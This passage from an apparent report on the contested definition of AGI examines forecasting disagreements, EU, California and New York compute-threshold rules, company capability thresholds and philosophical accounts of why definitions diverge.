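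The answers a survey offers can matter as much as the definition it uses. An earlier LEAP survey asked people to divide their probability among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI, leaving no suitable answer for anyone who expected less.

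### How much of the spread is wording

In the AI Impacts survey, the wording of the question affected forecasts roughly as much as who answered it. Adamczewski gives the answers of people who named the year by which they would expect an even chance of reaching each milestone. The median was 20 years away for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 70 for full automation of labour, so the wording moved it by 50 years. Answers to the same HLMI question ran from 7 to 50 years, a range of 43, even after leaving out the earliest and latest 15%.

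Wording can't explain why forecasts for the same question have changed over time. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the median date for Metaculus's harder question was 2062 in 2020 and 2032 in April 2026. The median was April 2030 in February 2025 and November 2030 in July 2026. Forecasters brought the date forward by about 30 years, then moved it back and forth by a year or two. In July 2026, the easier question's median was about three years earlier. For these forecasters, what happened in AI after 2020 moved the date far more than the choice between the two lists of tests.

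People also disagree about questions that leave little room for interpretation. Sarma and colleagues report that when LEAP asked in 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. The experts understood the question, and it had an answer within a year or so. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts on the panel's precisely worded questions to disagreement between experts.

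Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain "some, but not all" of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues trace these differences to three questions: whether larger versions of today's models will be enough, how quickly the economy will adopt them, and how quickly AI will improve once it does much of the research. Rosa and Tom disagree about the pace of progress, so no shared definition would make their dates match.

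Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and the heads of AI companies slightly faster. This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of the panel's 2050 forecast, but the forecasts Todd compared were mostly about model capabilities, and the date of AGI may depend on much else.

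Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted AI test scores for 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Some forecasters whose AGI dates are decades apart evidently expect similar test results. They disagree about how much a machine with those results could do outside the test, so another year of accurate score predictions would not show which of them is right.

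## Law and policy: governing general AI without agreeing what it is

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most detailed law on general AI, but it does not use the term AGI. It regulates the "general-purpose AI model", a category defined without comparing models to people. OpenAI's duties in Europe therefore did not change when Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September 2026. California and New York have also written laws for the most advanced models without defining AGI. Other official texts mention AGI or superintelligence, but most of these are requests to study it or proposals for rules that do not yet exist.

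### From a sentence to a number

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into other companies' products. The definition does not specify how wide the range must be or how well a model must perform to count as competent. Courts routinely interpret such vague terms, but a company needs to know whether the definition covers its model before it spends money on training.

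The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a precise list of the abilities and tasks that make a model general-purpose is not feasible. The Commission, the EU's executive, looks instead at how much computation went into training. It measures this in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is roughly the computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

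The compute threshold is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion because it produces text, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose if transcribing is all it does well. A model below the threshold could qualify "exceptionally" if it proved general enough. The guidelines give no test of generality for such cases, so a dispute would depend on the wording of the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

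The Act itself sets a higher threshold, at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce any "systemic risks" (roughly, large-scale harms to the public or the EU market), report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, but not by citing its safety measures, because the Commission regards those as ways to manage the risk rather than proof that there is none.

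Legal scholars disagree with parts of this reading. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not enough under the Act, since the model must also pose a systemic risk as another article defines it. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes this for ESM3, a protein-design model trained with only 10^24 FLOP. Hardly anyone would call ESM3 an AGI, but a biology model could be more dangerous than a chatbot with far wider abilities.

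The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

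### Counting one model's training

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, shows how the count works. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, gives it 1.6 trillion parameters, of which only 49 billion are active for any one token, and says that its main training run used 33 trillion tokens. For many language models, the Commission's guidelines offer the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

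where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is there because each parameter takes about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when training works out how to adjust it.

The formula is meant for models that use all their parameters on every token. DeepSeek's model doesn't, so the sensible value for P is 49 billion, and C comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than thirty times too much.

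| Legal category | Threshold | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, and generates language | 97 times the threshold |
| EU: presumed high-impact capabilities | 10^25 FLOP | 3% below the threshold |
| California: frontier model | 10^26 operations | About a tenth of the threshold |

The result in the middle row depends on what else counts. The EU total includes later training and the generation of private synthetic data, even data the developer throws away. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of "parent" models in distillation, where one model learns to imitate another. After the main run, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into a single model. The specialists' training might therefore not count, but the final model's training at this stage would.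 Another 3 × 10^23 FLOP would be enough to cross the line.

Providers' estimates are also allowed to be off by up to 30%. An estimate of 9.7 × 10^24 is acceptable if the true figure is anywhere from 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25, so a model honestly reported as below the threshold could be above it. This matters only for models near the threshold, but it matters a good deal to DeepSeek, because the Act exempts free, open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. If its model were above the threshold, DeepSeek could cite its own report, which puts the model three to six months behind the leading ones in reasoning. The Commission would then have to decide whether the model is far enough behind to avoid being classed as a systemic risk.

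### Why regulators count computation

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) called training compute the most suitable measure then available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it can be quantified and it correlates with both ability and risk. Companies also have to plan their compute in advance, so a regulator can learn that a model will cross a threshold before the model exists, whereas every test of AGI in this dispute needs a finished system.

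A second way to count training operations is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. An inspector can compare these figures with purchase records and electricity bills. In the Commission's example, an image model trained for 200,000 chip-hours, on chips running at 50% of their top speed of 300 trillion operations a second, used about 10^23 FLOP. But the inspector still depends on the company's records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical means of checking reported figures or discovering unreported training runs.

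Even an accurate count of training compute is a rough guide to ability, and the Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy". One of the small models it used to set its lower threshold has 3.8 billion parameters and falls below the threshold, while another has only 600 million and falls above it because it trained on eleven times as much text.

A larger gap is that the count leaves out computation after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a model can gain ability from computation during use, for instance by reasoning for longer or trying many answers and keeping the best. In the paper's illustration, a result that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3, with no extra training, when the harness kept its reasoning.

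The 10^25 threshold is also outdated, because "high-impact" is supposed to mean as capable as the most advanced models, and those have kept improving since lawmakers set the number in 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to an update, though experts and EU governments had urged one. The Commission can change the figure without a new act of parliament, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of it among the year's priorities. According to the same list, the Commission is postponing work on the other criteria for systemic risk, which are the ones that could cover a dangerous model trained with little compute.

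### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines the models it covers by their generality and the amount of computation used to train them. A "foundation model" is trained on broad data, designed "for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that it counts as a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations. Most of the law's duties apply only to frontier developers whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A start-up below that threshold would be exempt from most of them even if its model met every definition of AGI.

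New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same figure of 10^26, but added a cost test of $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model would also be covered if the distillation cost more than $5 million, a case the EU's count leaves out. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it, largely to bring it into line with California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

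An inspector could apply either law with a developer's accounts and training records. But 10^26 may still be the wrong number, and California has made its number harder to change than the EU's. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by removing the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates every year, which the legislature can ignore. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

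### Texts that name AGI or superintelligence

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in November 2024 that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Its one-sentence definition sets two thresholds, requiring AGI to be "as good as or better than human capabilities" in every cognitive domain and also to "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only matched a good professional in every field would meet the first threshold but not the second. An official deciding whether the programme had succeeded would have to choose which threshold to apply.

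The defence authorisation act for 2026 tells the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes examining technologies that could lead to AGI. A precise definition matters less here because nobody would be fined or lose a licence if the committee read the term too broadly.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those who didn't. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as a system that could work on its own for long periods towards broad goals, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control. Testers would look out for superintelligence, but a developer's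 duty to take part depends on the familiar threshold of 10^26 training operations.

That definition sets a low bar for ability. Matching people in most domains is close to what Google DeepMind's researchers call AGI, and they place superintelligence far above AGI. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, uses the word in the stronger sense, for systems that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It calls for a prohibition on developing them until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

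The statement's wording would apply too late to serve as a legal test. A ban on development has to stop people before the system exists, and nobody can test an unbuilt machine against all humans. Inspectors would need something to look for earlier, such as very large training runs or AI systems doing most of the research on their successors. The signatories could fairly answer that they wrote a demand, not a statute, and that campaigners against nuclear tests did not begin by specifying what a seismometer should detect. Still, the treaty's drafters would have to choose a measurable substitute, which some signatories might reject.

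The most prominent UN-linked work on AGI also faces the problem of defining it. In 2025, a panel led by the futurist Jerome Glenn reported to the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, which is made up of former Assembly presidents. The panel proposed a global AGI observatory, a certification system, a UN convention and a study of whether to create an agency. The observatory could work with a loose definition, but certifiers would have to decide which machines need a certificate, and a company that didn't want one could claim that its product was not AGI. The scientific panel that the General Assembly itself set up in August 2025 covers non-military AI in general, so it can work without defining AGI.

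| Text | Term | Level of ability required | Does a duty depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China commission, 2024 | AGI | As good as people, and also better than the best | No, it is a recommendation |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Superintelligence | Matches people in most domains, with autonomy and possible loss of control | No, the duty to be tested depends on compute |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025 | Superintelligence | Far better than all people at nearly everything | It would, if a law adopted the wording |

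A court could hear expert testimony on any of these definitions. Judging by the argument over Astra, well-qualified experts would give several incompatible answers.

### One Chinese word for two ideas

In Chinese, *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, because *tongyong* (通用) means "general" or "in general use". Chinese writers use the full term both for the human-level machine that Western companies say they are building and for the general-purpose category in the EU's AI Act.

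This matters most for a sentence from April 2023, in which the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong* AI. English-language commentators have often translated the term as AGI, which suggests that China's leaders had joined a race to match the human mind. The sentence could equally have been a response to ChatGPT, then five months old, and a call for large models that are useful in many industries. Measures that the city of Beijing published the next month support the second reading, because they have *tongyong* AI in the title and deal largely with computing power, training data, large models and their uses.

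The phrase is also used in the stronger sense. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has it in its Chinese name and does aim at human-like general intelligence. So "AGI" is sometimes the right translation, but readers can tell only from the rest of the document. Counting how often the phrase appears in Chinese policy papers would be a poor way to measure how much the government wants AGI. An American official who relied on such a count could end up arguing for a race because of a misreading of the word "general".

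### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish policies based on dangerous abilities rather than on compute or a definition of AGI. The policies say in advance which abilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model has one. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" in self-improvement if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

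These thresholds specify a task, a comparison group and a date for the comparison, all of which most definitions of AGI leave open. They also fit the uneven abilities of current models, since a system without long-term memory may still be able to help someone make a pathogen.

Such thresholds are harder to check than a count of operations. For example, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Its policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, and the company said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Five days earlier METR, which had seen internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that this was probably mostly because AI was helping with the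 research.

Including expected progress makes the rule more cautious, because the company can act before the acceleration happens. But it also means outsiders have to check a forecast instead of a measurement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The company can also change what it must do when it crosses its own thresholds, and in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

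SB 53 brings such policies closer to law. Large developers still set their own thresholds, but they must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the state can fine them for not following it.

### Who gains from a vague word

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the vagueness of AGI gives power to whoever fixes the working definition, because they decide when AGI counts as having arrived and therefore when any rule that depends on it begins to apply. He would ask of every definition who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise it. The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, which at first left the decision to one of the parties, did badly on nearly all of these questions.

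Sarma and colleagues in effect recommend avoiding the problem of definition. They want governments to reassess their plans after concrete events, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or automating more than half of AI research. The first could work well, because evaluators can set such projects and see whether the software runs. The second is harder to observe than it looks, because half of AI research could mean half the hours, tasks or ideas. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter has the same problem.

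There is a strong case for leaving the term "AGI" out of any rule that imposes duties. The EU's AI Office could write to providers in August without first deciding whether any of them had built an AGI, and a provider could not refuse to answer by disputing the term. A state that wanted to delay regulation could promise strict rules for AGI and leave the definition to a committee.

But a precise rule doesn't stop companies from influencing where the line goes. As SB 53 moved through the legislature, amendments removed its duties for models below the compute threshold and its requirement for independent audits, and raised the revenue that makes a developer "large" from $100 million to $500 million. Because a change to a number in a bill is public, anyone can see it and ask who wanted it, whereas a company that privately raises its standard for AGI leaves no record.

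## Why the definitions do not converge, and proposals to do without one

Lawmakers in the European Union and California avoided defining AGI by regulating something easier to measure. People who want to build AGI or predict its arrival can't avoid the question so easily, yet after more than twenty years the term still has no agreed meaning. There are at least six explanations, and more than one could be true, but they lead to different predictions. The disputes over OpenAI's contract, the forecasts and GPT-6 Astra give some evidence about which explanations matter most.

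### Different questions in the same word

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, suggest that rival definitions of AGI may be "answers to different questions posed in the same word". For example, human-level intelligence means thinking as well as people do, while human-like intelligence means thinking in the way they do. A machine could have either without the other. Subasioglu and Subasioglu are interested in human-like intelligence because they think a performance-based definition gives engineers no idea what to build.

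*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of AGI by two choices. The first is whether a system must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is whether those tasks are anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Together these choices give eight kinds of definition, which can differ further in their comparison group and threshold.

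If this explanation is right, many disputes should end once people say which question they are asking, and some do. When Shane Legg asks people why their dates for AGI differ from his, he sometimes finds that they expect the same events but define AGI differently.

It is not clear that each discipline has its own question. Chollet, Legg and Wang all work in AI, but Chollet defines intelligence by efficient learning, Legg by reaching goals and Wang by coping with limited resources. Hendrycks's group and Burnell's group both started from psychology but produced different lists of ten abilities. The purpose of a definition seems to matter more than its author's training. An employer wants to know whether a machine will do the job, while a researcher may want to know whether it learned the job or had the answers built in.

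### Is anyone generally intelligent?

A more radical explanation is that the definitions have nothing to converge on. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She argues that mental abilities conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners. A Santa Fe Institute summary of her talk *Transmission Versus Truth* applies the idea to the whole lifespan, with childhood suited to exploration, adulthood to gathering resources, and old age to caring for others and passing on culture.

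Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, argued instead on a podcast in December 2025 that people seem general only to themselves (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). His example was chess, which he thinks humans play badly because they can't hold enough positions in memory to search through them.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people who had evolved to hunt and gather could invent chess, let alone build a 747.

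Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues replied in their paper that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, because real brains have limited time and memory. They are right that the fraction is tiny. For example, there are about 10^18 possible pictures made of 60 black or white squares, and so about 2^(10^18) ways to sort them into two piles. If a brain could store 10^15 bits, it could learn at most 2^(10^15) of these sorting rules, a tiny share of the total. But nearly all of the rules are patternless lists of a billion billion pictures, which nobody needs to learn. The argument shows that people aren't universal learners, which Hassabis had already accepted for any finite system.

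Hassabis's own argument is also too broad. It applies equally to a home computer from the 1980s, which could compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, but which nobody called generally intelligent.

The ordinary meaning of "general" is somewhere between these extremes. A general store doesn't have to sell everything, only many of the things its customers want. Goldfeder and colleagues nevertheless reject several definitions of AGI as inconsistent because those definitions apply the word "general" to a limited range of tasks. LeCun's chess example is even weaker evidence, because it concerns how well people do one thing rather than how many things they can do.

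If mental abilities conflict in machines as Gopnik says they do in people, a model that improves at some should get worse at others. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the AGI Score's ten abilities and lower on none. This doesn't rule out trade-offs at a fixed level of resources, since newer models may benefit from better methods or more resources.

Goldfeder and colleagues predict that a machine built to both work out protein structures and fold laundry will do worse than a specialist at each task, unless it develops specialised parts internally. That exception makes the prediction hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), imagine a general model that becomes superhuman at chess by downloading a chess program. Such a model could be called either a generalist or a collection of specialists, so its success would not clearly count against the prediction.

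A weaker version of this explanation is more plausible. Current models have such uneven abilities that no single quantity describes them well, so anyone who defines AGI has to choose which abilities count. People can easily disagree about that choice, even if there is nothing wrong with the word "general".

### Gallie's champions

Some words stay in dispute however carefully people argue. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher Gallie (1956) imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no points, official judges or final day. One team specialises in bowling fast and another in bowling straight. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they think it plays best, and they try to win over the undecided. No rule could settle the dispute, but the supporters are still arguing about the same thing, since every team developed its style from the same admired example.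 Gallie thought people argue about art, democracy and social justice in much the same way.

He gave seven conditions for such a concept. AGI clearly meets most of them.

| Gallie's condition | Does AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word credits someone or something with a valued achievement | Mostly, though some people use AGI as the name of a danger |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, such as learning, memory and reasoning |
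| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes: Chollet puts learning first, and OpenAI's charter puts paid work first |
| What counts can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict | Yes: models that do calculus but forget names raised new questions |
| Each side knows that others contest its use of the word | Yes, at least among researchers |
| All sides accept the authority of one original example | Partly |
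| Competition between the uses plausibly improves the achievement | Partly |

*Unsocial Intelligence*, by Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart, helps to explain the first condition. The paper treats intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to say that it is worth having, so people with different values will define intelligence differently.

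It is least clear that AGI meets the sixth condition, which requires an original example. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, considers this condition the key to Gallie's theory and complains that other interpreters play it down. The human mind is the obvious candidate, and most definitions use people as the standard. But Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't mention people, and LeCun and his co-authors think treating humans as the model of generality is the basic mistake.

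Without a shared example, Gallie would suspect that the term is merely confused, covering several achievements that people only need to tell apart. One way to test this is to offer the parties separate names and see whether they keep arguing. Gallie observed that people go on arguing about democracy even after someone points out that they use the word differently. Many users of "AGI" have given it up quite easily. OpenAI and Microsoft replaced it with dates, and some forecasters now ask about software tasks of a given length. But when Chen and his co-authors wrote that current models have general intelligence, Marcus and others objected to their use of the term. AGI seems to be a contested concept for some researchers and a merely ambiguous one for most companies and forecasters.

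Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets Gallie's sixth condition. He relies only on the weaker prediction that more evidence about what machines can do won't by itself end the disagreement. The argument over Astra supports this prediction, because people who accepted the same test results still reached opposite conclusions.

### When it is fair to move the bar

People also change their standards when machines meet them. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defines the AI effect as assuming that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, then deciding that it doesn't once they succeed. The opposite mistake is the ELIZA effect, named after the 1960s chatbot, in which people see intelligence in a machine that has little. Turing anticipated both effects when he wrote that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in something whose behaviour we can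 explain and predict.

Machines have changed how psychologists test people. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) describes how numerical calculation, prominent in intelligence tests such as Thurstone's of 1938, lost importance as calculating machines developed. The paper attributes this to our reserving the word "intelligent" for what is exceptional, since a skill stops being exceptional once everyone has a machine for it. Another possible explanation is that arithmetic became less useful. In either case, the change applied to people too, so it was not designed to exclude machines.

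*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) notes that first chess and then the Turing test stopped being accepted as tests of intelligence, and asks whether the criteria would have to change again if machines passed the remaining tests. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) points out that revising a test may also reflect a better understanding of intelligence.

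A test of general intelligence relies on the assumption that a machine that passes it has some wider ability. Changing the test after a machine passes is fair if the machine turns out to lack that ability, but evasive if the only objection to the test is that a machine passed it.

By this standard, dropping chess was fair, because the programs that mastered it could do nothing else. Dropping the five-minute Turing test was also fair, because GPT-4.5 passed it when told to act like a shy teenager and failed it without those instructions. Asking for more than ARC-AGI-3 is fair too, because its games cover only a small part of what people learn, but requiring recursive self-improvement would not be, because no human tester had to do it.

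In some apparent cases of the AI effect, nobody has moved the goalposts. One researcher proposes a test, a machine passes it, and someone else, who never accepted the test, says that passing it proves nothing. Tim Maudlin hasn't moved the goalposts either, since he said, commenting on Daily Nous, that no performance would persuade him.

The bar for AGI has fallen as well as risen, which suggests that the AI effect, the tendency to raise the bar after a success, is not the main reason for the disagreement. According to Science News, many researchers first expected AGI to do any human task, including fixing a car, then any task a person could do at a computer, and more recently only most of the economically valuable ones. They dropped the physical tasks because robots were making slow progress.

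### Who gains from the definition

Companies have raised a great deal of money to build AGI without agreeing on what it is. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites two OpenAI deals that had AGI as a stated aim, Microsoft's $10 billion partnership in January 2023 and a funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025 that valued the company at $300 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a company's executives may feel pressure to declare AGI because investors have paid for it and because appearing to lead the field attracts customers and staff. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that people who warn of human extinction also help sustain the idea of an AI with supreme abilities.

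This explanation fits Jensen Huang, who announced AGI while promising more of his company's chips. It also fits Musk, who needed GPT-4 to be AGI for part of his lawsuit. OpenAI's behaviour is harder to explain this way. Until April 2026, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended its revenue payments to Microsoft, but OpenAI never made one. Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era only after the term had stopped affecting the contract. OpenAI may have doubted that it could convince the panel, in which case a financial interest isn't enough to prompt a claim that somebody else has to check.

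Researchers have interests of their own. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a new goal for AI that, in their view, points towards models of the world and self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from data without human labels. LeCun, a co-author, now works at AMI Labs on technology meant to go beyond today's language models. This connection doesn't make the proposal wrong, but he and other critics look for the same kind of connection in the companies' definitions.

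Money probably affects which definitions become famous more than it affects whether people agree. Legg and Hutter had collected about seventy definitions of intelligence by 2007, before anyone could raise billions of dollars by promising AGI.

### Vague only at close range

A vague word can be good enough until someone has to act on it. In June 2026, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to a destination like the Bay Area. A driver leaving New York can head there without a street address, but near the end of the trip has to choose between San Francisco and San Jose, which are in different directions.

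Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes the same point in *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026), calling AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She thinks the term was useful in the early 2000s, when every real system was narrow and far from meeting any definition. Today's best systems meet some definitions and fall well short of others because AI has improved unevenly. If it had improved evenly at everything, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

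The choice of definition matters for Deskhand, the hypothetical office system, but would not matter for a sufficiently weaker or stronger one. Changing one choice at a time gave five definitions of AGI, and Deskhand met only one of them. An early version that matched the median adult on 200 of the 1,000 tasks would have met none. A successor that matched specialists at every mental and manual task, and remembered what it learned, would meet all five.

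This explains the timing of the dispute better than the other explanations. In 2005 hardly anyone needed to choose between the definitions, because no machine was close to meeting any of them. By September 2026, Astra met some of them but not others. This explanation also suggests that some of the disagreement will disappear as machines improve, at least among definitions based on performance. Better performance would not change the view of Roli and colleagues, who exclude every program on an ordinary computer.

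The definitions of AGI differed from the start because people wanted it for different purposes. This mattered little until machines became good enough to serve some of those purposes but not others.

Toner recommends the term "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, because such AI is still far enough off for a vague term to be useful. But the term may already be too vague, since the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the *Statement on Superintelligence* use it for very different levels of ability.

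### Why AGI may not be a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor think a better definition wouldn't help much. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible goal for the Manhattan Project because an explosion was unmistakable and had immediate effects. They don't expect AGI to be unmistakable or to have immediate effects. Brockman's uncertainty about which model would cross most people's threshold supports their view that AGI won't be unmistakable.

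They trace the trouble to a mismatch. People care about AGI because of what it might do to the world, but a definition has to describe the machine, and a machine's effects depend on much else. They find a flaw in each of three common kinds of definition:

- **Effects on the world.** These depend on what people allow. An AI can't replace a medical researcher if nobody lets it run large experiments on patients, however capable it is.
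- **Inner workings.** These are hard to observe, and AI could change the economy long before it works like a human mind.
- **Behaviour in tests.** Developers can improve a model's scores without making it more useful.

This explains well why each kind of definition disappoints somebody. But Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call it a category error to test in a laboratory whether an AI outperforms people at their jobs. The Remote Labor Index comes fairly close to such a test by using real freelance projects, though it can't show how an AI would fit into an organisation.

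Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people let it do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses "powerful AI" for a system that can prove unsolved theorems, order materials and direct experiments. Proving theorems is a capability, while ordering materials also requires permission. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that people can withhold such permission from very capable systems, but that is a claim about companies and governments, and it doesn't follow from how AGI is defined.

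Even if AGI isn't a milestone, a narrower capability might be. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warning of AI that can improve itself, and they point out that a system could have this ability without being an AGI, or be an AGI without having it. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress makes the question of self-improvement more urgent.

### Giving up the goal

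*Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, by Blili-Hamelin and fifteen co-authors, describes six traps that they believe talk of AGI makes worse.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of Consensus | A shared word hides disagreement about goals | Two forecasts of "AGI" that describe different events |
| Supercharging Bad Science | Vague concepts lead to poor experiments and claims nobody can refute | Taking a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as evidence of "imagination" |
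| Presuming Value-Neutrality | Researchers present a choice of values as purely technical | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence |
| Goal Lottery | Luck or incentives select a goal that has too little merit | Chasing the top score on a popular benchmark |
| Generality Debt | Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone hard decisions | Promising a system for "any" task without saying what it must do well |
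| Normalized Exclusion | Affected people and relevant experts have no say in the goals | Claiming to replace professionals without consulting them |

They recommend setting specific goals, pursuing many different goals at once, and involving more people in choosing them. *Unsocial Intelligence* gives examples of choices these people might want to discuss. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within months, which treats making money as the mark of ability. The Levels of AGI framework left out physical tasks without explaining why, although a physical task can be as easy to test as a mental one.

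Most of these traps existed before AGI became fashionable. For example, researchers also chased benchmark scores for narrow systems. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* makes a plausible case that the term adds to these problems, but it doesn't compare research aimed at AGI with otherwise similar research. If the field must have one overall goal, the paper suggests that it be supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a better goal morally, but it is even vaguer than AGI, and researchers could disagree about it in the same ways.

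### New rules and a new target

Aguilera Briones accepts that several definitions will remain in use, and in June 2026 he proposed rules for comparing them. His framework, DAF-AGI, uses five criteria to score how suitable a definition is for settling public claims. It also includes questions about who controls the definition and who profits from it.

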